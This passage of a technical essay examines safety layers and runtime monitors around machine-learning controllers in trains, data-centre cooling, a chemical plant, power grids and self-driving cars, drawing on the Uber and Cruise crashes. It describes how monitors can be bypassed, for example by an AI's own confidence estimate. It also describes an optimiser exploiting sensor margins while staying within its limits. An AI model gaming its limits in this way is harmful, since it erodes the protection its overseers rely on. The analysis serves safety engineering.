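The control centre's computer did check for such disappearances, but it raised about 3,000 alarms a week for missed trains and another 5,000 for empty sections that seemed occupied. Alarms from the faulty circuit cleared without any action from the controllers. The NTSB concluded that nobody in the control centre could have been expected to notice the danger.

After two near-collisions in 2005, the operator's engineers had devised a better maintenance test for track circuits, which would have exposed the fault earlier, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it. An integrity level calculated at the design stage assumes that such tests take place.

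### What the driver still does

In a GoA2 train, the driver covers hazards that ETCS does not. Engineers from European manufacturers and railways examined what happens at GoA3 and GoA4, where there is no driver. The design they reviewed kept the driving module at Basic Integrity, partly so that the same module could also work at GoA2. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm that this was safe. They calculated how often each function may fail after allowing for the protection that other systems provide:

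| Function of the driving module | Tolerable failures per hour | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Stop exactly at the intended place | above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Calculate operating speed and acceleration | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

The separation argument holds where ETCS covers the hazard. According to the analysis, ETCS fully controls speeding and overrunning, provided its input data are correct, and the function that determines the maximum authorised speed needs no safety rating. But ETCS does not stop the module from opening doors at the wrong moment or letting a train roll away while passengers are boarding.

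Foreste and colleagues suggest adding independent protection or letting a safety-rated module supervise the dangerous outputs. For example, train protection could check that the train is aligned with the platform and keep any doors beyond the platform closed. These measures widen the safety envelope so that the driving module can remain uncertified.

Fire is harder to handle because stopping, the usual fallback, may be dangerous. On today's trains, the brakes apply if the driver does not acknowledge a passenger alarm within ten seconds, and the driver can override them to get out of a tunnel. A driverless train with a fire on board should likewise continue to a station or rescue point, but it can do so only if the driving module still works. The analysis leaves open whether the module should then count as safety relevant. If it does, developers can no longer replace it without new safety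 evidence.

### Obstacles on open track

ETCS does not detect a fallen tree, a car stuck on a level crossing or a person on the line. Many driverless metros keep people and objects off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors. Main lines run for long distances through open country, so a driverless train there needs onboard equipment to watch the track ahead.

safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project, assumes that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles in such surroundings, and notes that no railway safety standard exists for AI perception. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, likewise describe learned components as typical of driverless designs.

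The Dutch railway operator NS tested such a system between June and September 2025. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede, on a line shared with ordinary traffic. The train carried no passengers and had a safety driver aboard. A learned model searched camera images for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. The train slowed down if a person was standing near the track and stopped if a person was on the track or very close to it. It also braked if the perception system reported a fault.

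In daylight tests in a yard, the system detected people at 50 to 70 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² can travel at no more than about 30 km/h if it is to stop 15 metres short of a person detected at 50 metres, even if its brakes act immediately. That speed is adequate for moving trains around a yard, but the line between the two towns has a limit of 125 km/h, from which the same train needs about 600 metres to stop.

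Most of the false alarms were errors on the safe side, caused by people standing behind the platform safety line and by trains on the next track in curves. Misses occurred mainly in distant or crowded scenes. The trial covered 9 hours and 45 minutes of automatic running, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. Even with no dangerous errors, a trial of this length could only show, at 95% confidence, that such errors occur less than about once every three hours.

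For technical failures that could directly kill a few people, Foreste and colleagues start from a limit of one failure in ten million hours, before allowing for other protection. Supporting that limit by testing alone would take about 3,400 years of continuous running. A human driver would probably not meet it, and at full speed often cannot stop for something on the line. Regulators could reasonably ask instead whether the system detects obstacles at least as well as an alert driver. To answer that, developers need recordings of rare events in all kinds of weather. *Complete Data Annotation* (Europe's Rail, 2025) identifies the lack of representative, standardised data as an obstacle to training and testing these systems.

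Using a camera and a laser scanner together can reduce misses, but heavy snow could blind both at once, so developers have to measure how often the two sensors fail together.

While a driver is still watching the track, a vision system that can only slow the train adds protection even if it misses many obstacles. Without a driver, there may be nothing else to stop the train if the system misses one. Braking after a reported camera fault does not help with such misses, because a model that overlooks a person indicates a clear track, as the circuit at Fort Totten indicated an empty section. The operator could still replace the program that chooses the energy-saving speed without new evidence about obstacle detection, but retraining the vision model would change the safety layer.

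## Cooling systems, chemical plants and power grids

AI programs have adjusted the cooling of Google's data centres since 2018 and the valves of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. In both places, engineers limit what the program may do, and conventional control takes over when the program stops. An overheated data centre mostly costs money, but a chemical plant can burn or release toxic gas, so it also has protective equipment that works separately from the controls. Engineers choose that equipment based on how many emergencies they expect each year, and an optimiser can change how often emergencies occur.

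### DeepMind's control of data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for fans, pumps and chillers, and data-centre staff decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the energy savings of this advisory system at about 40% of what the cooling had used. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The next version therefore controlled the equipment directly:

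1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards the combinations it is unsure about and those that break a list of limits written by the operators. It picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks this choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

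The local check is the safety layer, and it would still work if Google replaced the networks. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time and return to the fixed rules that previously ran the cooling. The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

Energy savings, measured against the period before AI control, rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google had deliberately given the program a narrow operating range, which limited the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Widening the range would change the safety envelope, so it would require a safety review even if the AI stayed the same.

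Google engineered its limits without having them certified. Gamble and Gao describe eight safety mechanisms but mention no safety standard or integrity level. Going without certification is reasonable where the main danger is overheated servers.

The extent of the system's use today is less clear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that DeepMind's networks manage cooling across Google's worldwide fleet, but it dates them to 2016 and credits them with a 40% saving. That date and saving are those of the advisory system, so the article is weak evidence of how many data centres the AI controls directly.

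### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a much more detailed account of a related program. They tested it on the chilled-water plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The program controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes it worked through these steps:

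1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which respected 59 limits on the commands themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with the sensor readings that 24 further limits applied to.
3. It discarded any combination predicted to break one of those 24 limits, with a wider margin where the ten networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use. In 5% of cases it tried a promising one it was less sure about, in order to learn.

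The 59 command limits were certain to hold, because the program never evaluated a combination that broke one. The 24 sensor limits depended on prediction, because a command that seems harmless at first can make the water too warm ten minutes later. The same networks that chose the settings made these predictions, and the developers retrained the networks every day. The AI was therefore its own monitor for the sensor limits, so the separation argument did not apply to them.

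The building's own control system could still change an unsafe command. It also took over if a reading went past its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Waiting until a limit is passed is acceptable because slightly warm water does little harm for a short time.

Writing the limits down was difficult. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the program with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the conventional controller. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

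To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller for three months and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports savings of 13% at the mixed-use complex and 9% on the campus. These figures are lower than Google's, but the comparison is much fairer, and engineers had tuned the conventional controllers before the trials. The survey describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

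One of the program's discoveries shows how an optimiser uses up spare margin. Water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the pipe sensor measured at 43°F. The AI learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which raised the pipe reading to the 45°F limit. This saved energy and broke no rule. But if the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, the AI's setting would have made the water 2°F too warm, while the old setting would have kept it within the limit.

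### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Two valves determine the liquid level in the distillation column and how much waste heat it uses. Conventional automation could not cope with weather changes, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa.

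Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning program on a simulation of the column. Engineers compared its behaviour with past plant data, and for six months operators typed in the suggestions they agreed with. The program then controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it ran continuously for 35 days (840 hours) and that all the product was good enough to sell. In interviews published in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators were nervous at first and phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways nobody had thought of.

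After a maintenance shutdown, an improved version started in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after almost a year of operation. During that time it used about 40% less steam than manual control, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the AI had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. All these figures come from the supplier and its customer.

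The AI works behind several barriers. As Sakura put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the AI's commands. The plant's existing alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, devices that automatically block an action unless certain conditions are met. The control system also works with emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment, and operators can stop the AI and return to normal control.

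Engineers wrote the rules that constrain the AI for this project, and the companies do not describe them as certified. The interlocks and shutdown equipment were there before the AI and protect the plant regardless of what controls the valves. Such equipment is usually built to a safety standard, but the companies do not state its integrity level.

The four-year record cannot replace that equipment. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in those roughly 35,000 hours, the record would only show, at 95% confidence, that such failures happen less often than about once every 16 months. Showing that the system meets the loosest limit in IEC 61508 would take more than eight times as many hours, and the count would restart with the new model that staff are developing.

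### Why hazardous plants separate control from protection

Suppose a heated vessel has a controller that adjusts the heat and a trip that automatically cuts the heat off when the pressure gets too high. If both rely on the same pressure gauge and that gauge sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps heating the vessel and the trip does nothing.

Sharing a gauge between the controller and the trip can undo most of the trip's protection, even if the gauge causes few of the controller's failures. Suppose controller failures cause dangerous pressure once in ten years, and an independent trip misses one emergency in 1,000. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. If 5% of the controller failures come from a shared gauge that also stops the trip from detecting the pressure, an accident happens about once in 200 years.

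IEC 61511 is the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which stops it when something goes wrong. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, explains that companies normally keep the two systems apart to reduce common-cause failures and design errors that affect both. It wrote its guidance for buyers of products that combine the two systems, because closer integration can weaken the separation.

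Separate gauges matter more when an optimiser is in control. A human operator may distrust a pressure reading that has not moved all day, but a program that minimises energy use will run the vessel until the gauge reads the limit, as the cooling program did with the pipe sensor.

US nuclear law requires power reactors to keep their protection and control systems separate, under Criterion 24 of the general design criteria ("Separation of Protection and Control Systems"). If any single part of the control system fails, or a part shared by both systems fails or is out of service, the remaining system must still meet all the reliability, redundancy and independence requirements for protection. The two systems may be connected only if this does not significantly reduce safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists this criterion among the rules for digital control systems. Its regulations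 also make certain engineering standards for safety systems binding, and which standards apply depends partly on the date of the plant's licence.

The NRC is less strict with research reactors and other small installations. Its guidance assumes that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk to the public without separating protection from other systems, although high-power test reactors may need the separation. The degree of separation required thus depends on how much harm a failure could do, and Google's engineered limits are consistent with that principle.

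### How an optimiser changes the accident rate

Separation keeps a controller fault from disabling the trip, but the controller still affects how often the trip has to work. If nothing else stands between a missed emergency and an accident, then

$$\text{accidents per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}.$$

If a safety trip fails once in 1,000 demands and there is one demand a year, an accident happens once in 1,000 years. With one demand a month, the accident rate is 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 a year, or one in about 83 years. To bring the rate back to one in 1,000 years, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 12,000 demands.

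An optimiser can cause such an increase even while controlling the plant better than people did. Suppose a reactor produces more when it runs hotter, and a trip shuts it down at a fixed temperature. Under manual control, the temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2°C. An AI program halves this to 1°C. The table assumes that hourly temperature values are independent and normally distributed.

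| Control | Standard deviation | Target below trip temperature | Demands on the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 2°C | 7.4°C | about one a year |
| AI, same target | 1°C | 7.4°C | practically none |
| AI, higher target | 1°C | 3°C | about one a month |

The AI makes the plant much safer if the company keeps the old target, but if the company uses the steadier control to run 4.4°C hotter, the trip has to act 12 times as often. Real temperatures have more extreme swings than the normal distribution predicts, so the exact figures would differ.

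This effect predates AI. Yokogawa notes that conventional advanced control also reduces deviations and so lets plants operate closer to their limits. At Yokkaichi, the AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and staff would like to reduce this to about 2%. Whether the tighter control leads to more or fewer emergencies depends on where staff then set the target.

The 83-year figure also depends on how the trip fails. The multiplication assumes that every demand carries the same independent risk, for example because some pressure rises are too fast for the valve. But a valve may rust in place and stay stuck until somebody tests it. With yearly tests, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so a valve that is stuck one-thousandth of the time gets stuck about once in 500 years. Accidents from this cause cannot happen more often than that, however many demands there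 are.

IEC 61508 limits failures per hour when demands are frequent, because the rate at which faults occur is then what matters. An optimiser that raises the demand rate from one a year to one a month can therefore change which of the standard's requirements apply to the trip, even though the trip itself has not changed.

### What credit an uncertified controller can earn

A safety study under IEC 61511 treats the ordinary control system first as a possible cause of accidents. Engineers may also count it as a layer of protection, because a working controller can correct a disturbance that began elsewhere. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, the standard caps the risk reduction they can claim for this at a factor of ten, so they must assume that the controller fails to help in at least one in ten emergencies. To claim more, they must design and manage the control system itself under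 IEC 61511.

Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years. With full credit for the controller and a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident happens once in

$$10 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

If an AI controller itself causes a disturbance once in ten years, engineers can't sensibly credit the same controller with stopping it, so the result is one accident in 10,000 years.

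Kenexis adds that the control system may appear at most twice in any one accident scenario, and that a standby copy of the controller does not count as redundancy. The same limits would apply to the fixed rules around Yokogawa's AI. If those rules run in the plant's ordinary control system, they can count for at most a tenfold risk reduction, and only if they keep working when the AI goes wrong.

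Engineers must also estimate the demand rate, which is how often the controller creates an emergency that the safety system has to handle. The lowest rate that IEC 61508 lets them assume for an uncertified controller is about one dangerous failure in 11 years, but that limit was meant for controllers that break. In the temperature example, the optimiser creates an emergency every month while working exactly as designed, so engineers who used only its failure rate would underestimate the demand rate by a factor of more than 100.

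The plant's operators can prevent this by setting a minimum gap between the target and the trip temperature, and storing it where the AI cannot change it. They can also count how often the trip acts and redo the safety study if the count rises, as with the intervention limit suggested for aircraft.

### Guidance for nuclear and industrial operators

The nuclear separation rules do not depend on how a controller works, so they also apply to an AI controller in a power reactor. In 2024 the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice for developers of AI systems, but it was not binding and did not change these rules.

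Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the US, have issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary guidance for industry in general. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance covers all machine learning, but its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce false but plausible information.

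For other AI systems, the agencies recommend measures that largely match the practice at Yokkaichi:

- Operators should test the AI away from the live plant first.
- They should define thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person.
- They should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, to the plant's existing safety procedures.
- Staff should keep practising manual control, because they may lose the skill if the AI does the work every day.

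CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. This advice fits the AI at Yokkaichi less well, because that system was introduced so that operators would not have to deal with the valves every 15 minutes. If a person had to approve each change, most of that benefit would disappear. Their guidance also mentions a less demanding arrangement, in which a person has to step in only when the plant crosses a set threshold. That works if the process changes slowly enough for the person to understand what has happened and respond.

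The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An advisory program can work this way, but Google's 2018 controller cannot, because it runs in the cloud and sends commands to the data centre every five minutes. An attacker who took over that connection could send any command the local limits allow. In a hazardous plant, such a connection must not give access to the protective system's settings, since an attacker who could raise a trip limit would invalidate the separation argument without altering the AI.

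### The Iberian blackout

In the examples so far, the protective function guards one vessel or one building, which it can shut down without harming the others. On a power grid, shutting down one machine to protect it can endanger others. Such shutdowns contributed to the blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, in which no AI was involved.

A grid has to keep its voltage within a range. Voltage tends to rise when transmission lines carry little power. Many generators can bring it down by absorbing reactive power, which is power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Generators also have protection that disconnects them when the voltage gets high enough to risk damaging their equipment. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises further for the generators that remain.

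ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence. Earlier that day, operators had successfully damped swings in the grid, but the measures they used also raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range. Then the disconnections began:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
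| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The blackout was complete by 12:33:29, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain did not regain full power until four o'clock the next morning, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

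The panel points to several weaknesses in voltage control rather than a single cause, and protective equipment did not start the problem. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional generators absorbed less than they should have. Staff had to manually connect reactors, which lower the voltage. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

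The disconnections then raised the voltage further. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV in normal operation, while some generators were permitted to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Such a narrow margin is dangerous because one disconnection can trigger the next. Suppose ten power plants have rules to disconnect at 435, 436, 437 kV and so on up to 444, and the voltage reaches 435. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.5 kV, the first plant disconnects, the voltage settles at 435.5 and no other plant follows. If each raises it by 1.5 kV, the first disconnection triggers the second, and soon all ten plants have disconnected, even though each followed its own rule.

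In the real event, the panel found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so some plants may have disconnected when they should have stayed on. But even a plant that disconnected at 440 kV, as the rules allowed, stopped absorbing reactive power just when the grid needed it. Protection that is correct for one plant can therefore worsen a failure of the whole system, and in Spain the permitted settings made this likely.

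The grid's last line of defence is automatic equipment that cuts off some customers to restore the balance when there is too little generation. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that its defence systems also activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. They were built for a shortage of power, and the problem was too much voltage. Cutting off customers can raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less power. The ENTSO-E panel recommends changes to voltage control and protection settings, and a defence plan that can deal with rapid voltage changes.

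An AI optimiser could cause a similar problem without breaking any local limit. The panel found that some plants changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. If one company's optimiser controlled hundreds of batteries and they all responded to an electricity price in the same second, each battery could stay within its certified limits while the total change disrupted the grid. The safety layer at each site would not intervene, so the grid operator would need to limit how fast the batteries' combined output may change.

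The fallback needs the same attention. Suppose a cloud-based AI cuts the one-megawatt cooling load of each of 1,000 buildings by 10%. If the cloud service fails and every building returns to conventional control at once, as it should, demand jumps by 100 MW. That is less than a third of the first disconnection in Granada, and a healthy grid would absorb it. With ten times as many buildings, the jump would be 1,000 MW, more than any of the three disconnections in Spain. The buildings could spread out the increase by each waiting a random few minutes before switching back, provided the delay is safe for their cooling systems.

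## Road vehicles: when the safety layer needs AI to see

On a railway, the safety layer gets the positions of other trains from track circuits and the interlocking. A car has no equivalent, so its safety layer has to find other road users with cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar), which usually takes machine learning in a busy street. The rule for keeping a safe distance may be simple and proven, but it protects only the people and vehicles that the perception system detects.

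### A planner and a checker

In many designs, a neural network plans the car's path for the next few seconds and a simpler program checks it. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one such system, SafetyNet. Its rule-based layer changes the network's path if the car could not physically follow it, if it breaks a traffic rule, or if a collision is likely. Another system, FusionAssurance, calculates a compromise between the network's path, the desired speed, comfort and the risk from obstacles. Because risk is only one of the factors it weighs, the method works more like a penalty than a fixed envelope. Some researchers use vision-language models as checkers for their broader knowledge of the world, but these models can respond slowly and describe things that aren't there.

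Formal guarantees are rare in research on end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a path or a steering command. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most public papers show better benchmark results instead, and that practical systems will probably need runtime limits around the network.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known checking rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated that showing a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. They proposed RSS as a set of rules that engineers can verify mathematically instead.

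Its basic rule is about not hitting the car in front. The gap must be at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by at most $a$, and after that it brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

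Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 - 25 = 29.35 \text{ m}.$$

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has half a second to react. It must then brake at 5 m/s² or more, or stay still if it has stopped, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, because every dangerous period ends in a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. With several cars nearby, the program calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to repeat the proof for movement along the lane, and translates the proven model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

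The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and does not reverse. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, the rear car hits it at about 7 m/s despite following the rule. A designer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the required gap would then grow to 54 metres, and the lane would carry about 40% fewer cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

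RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash. The car can still be hit, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it. A further rule requires the car to avoid crashes caused by others when it can do so without causing another.

All of this depends on correct measurements. If the front car in the example is travelling at 15 m/s but the perception system reports 20, the formula still gives a gap of 29 metres when the car behind needs 40. If the perception system misses the front car altogether, the program has no gap to check.

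### Nvidia's two driving stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a production system of this type. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Kani writes that the company's software runs an end-to-end AI driver alongside a conventional safety stack, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Nvidia says the conventional stack is safety-certified and includes perception as well as planning. The AI stack runs Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and driving actions. Nvidia calls the current version of the system "Level 2++", which means the driver still has to supervise it.

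*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a "Policy & Safety Evaluator" that monitors confidence in real time and switches the system to the conventional stack when confidence drops. If this confidence is the AI's own estimate, an AI that is confidently wrong stays in control, which is the kind of bypass that Wan and colleagues warn about. The AI's confidence matters much less if the conventional stack also checks every path with its own perception.

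Outside bodies have assessed several parts of the system:

- Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. The rating covers the whole car, including crash protection, automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance.
- The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's cybersecurity process.
- Nvidia's operating system conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems.
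- TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes an inspection lab that checks whether partners have integrated NVIDIA's safety elements correctly. NVIDIA says an outside body, ANAB, has accredited the lab, but NVIDIA runs it.

This is useful evidence about the car and its engineering, but it does not show whether the conventional stack catches the AI's mistakes. Figures for how often the conventional stack takes over and how often both stacks miss the same hazard would support a separation argument, but Kani gives neither.

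### Two research monitors

More figures are available for research prototypes, though mostly from simulation. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a monitor for a car approaching a signal that turns amber. The monitor compares the distance to the signal with the distance the car needs to stop and the distance it can cover before red. If the car can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time, the monitor orders emergency braking.

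In 100 simulated runs at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car never broke a traffic-light rule. The monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond target. It detected every relevant signal up to 76 metres away and none beyond that. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 76 metres from about 90 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from 72 km/h or less.

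The monitor mistook one or two signals for other lanes for the car's own at 20 to 25 metres away, and three or four below 10 metres. It could then make the car brake needlessly for another lane's red light, or let it through on red because another lane's light was green. The stopping-distance rule is a few lines of arithmetic, but the monitor finds the signals with YOLOv5, a neural network. The rule also relies on the car noticing the change from green to amber, which Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume it does reliably.

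*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests whether the safety envelope covers enough kinds of failure. A command can be safe for the next few seconds but still send the car into a closed area or past a required checkpoint, or leave it with too little fuel to finish. The paper's monitor simulates several steps ahead and rejects commands that would risk a collision or make the mission fail.

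Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands into 108 simulated drives per method. A conventional Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and 44% of its drives succeeded, the same as with no monitor. The mission-level monitor detected faults in 59% of drives and raised the success rate to 73%. It also cut the share of drives that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. With the prediction length they recommend, it wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands in drives without faults.

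In all 30 drives that still failed, the fallback had started but could not prevent the mission from failing, and 24 of them also failed on ordinary driving safety. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. All the faults were in the car's commands rather than in its perception, so the results are little evidence of how well the monitor would work if the car missed a pedestrian.

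### One set of eyes for both channels

Some designs deliberately let the checker use the planner's perception. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds five driving rules to a learned driver without retraining it. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies all five. The driver's network produces both the command and the guard's description of the scene in a single calculation. This design needs little extra computation and can catch a bad decision about a pedestrian the network has detected. If the network misses the pedestrian, the command and the check are both wrong.

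*Synergistic Simplex* also passes obstacle detections, lane estimates and the car's speed from the learned layer to the safety layer. Its analysis of how faults spread excludes links that would carry an error from one control cycle into the next and leaves them for later work. However, a tracker that uses a pedestrian's position from a second ago needs such links.

A collision in Tempe, Arizona, shows what a checker with shared perception would have had to work with. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the car interpreted her:

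| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | switching between vehicle and unknown object | switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
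| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's car had no separate checker, but its log records the data one would have received. At 44 mph, with braking of 7 m/s² and a half-second delay, the car needed about 38 metres to stop, so a checker would have had to act about two seconds before the impact. At that moment the software was predicting a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Given that prediction, even a perfect stopping-distance rule would have let the car continue.

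The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software could also increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s². It could not avoid the collision within these limits, and in such cases it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

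The actual fallback was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe.

Uber's converted Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever that system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the results are good evidence that a safety system with its own perception could have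 caught an error that a checker using Uber's perception would have repeated.

### When the fallback drags a pedestrian

If a self-driving car has a serious problem, it usually tries to stop somewhere stable, which is called reaching a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, despite its name.

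On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and came to a stop with her underneath. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her along the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The published version of Exponent's analysis also has large redactions, but its account of the fallback is clear:

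1. The car had an inaccurate record of the pedestrian's position and concluded that she had hit its side.
2. After a side impact, the software pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position.
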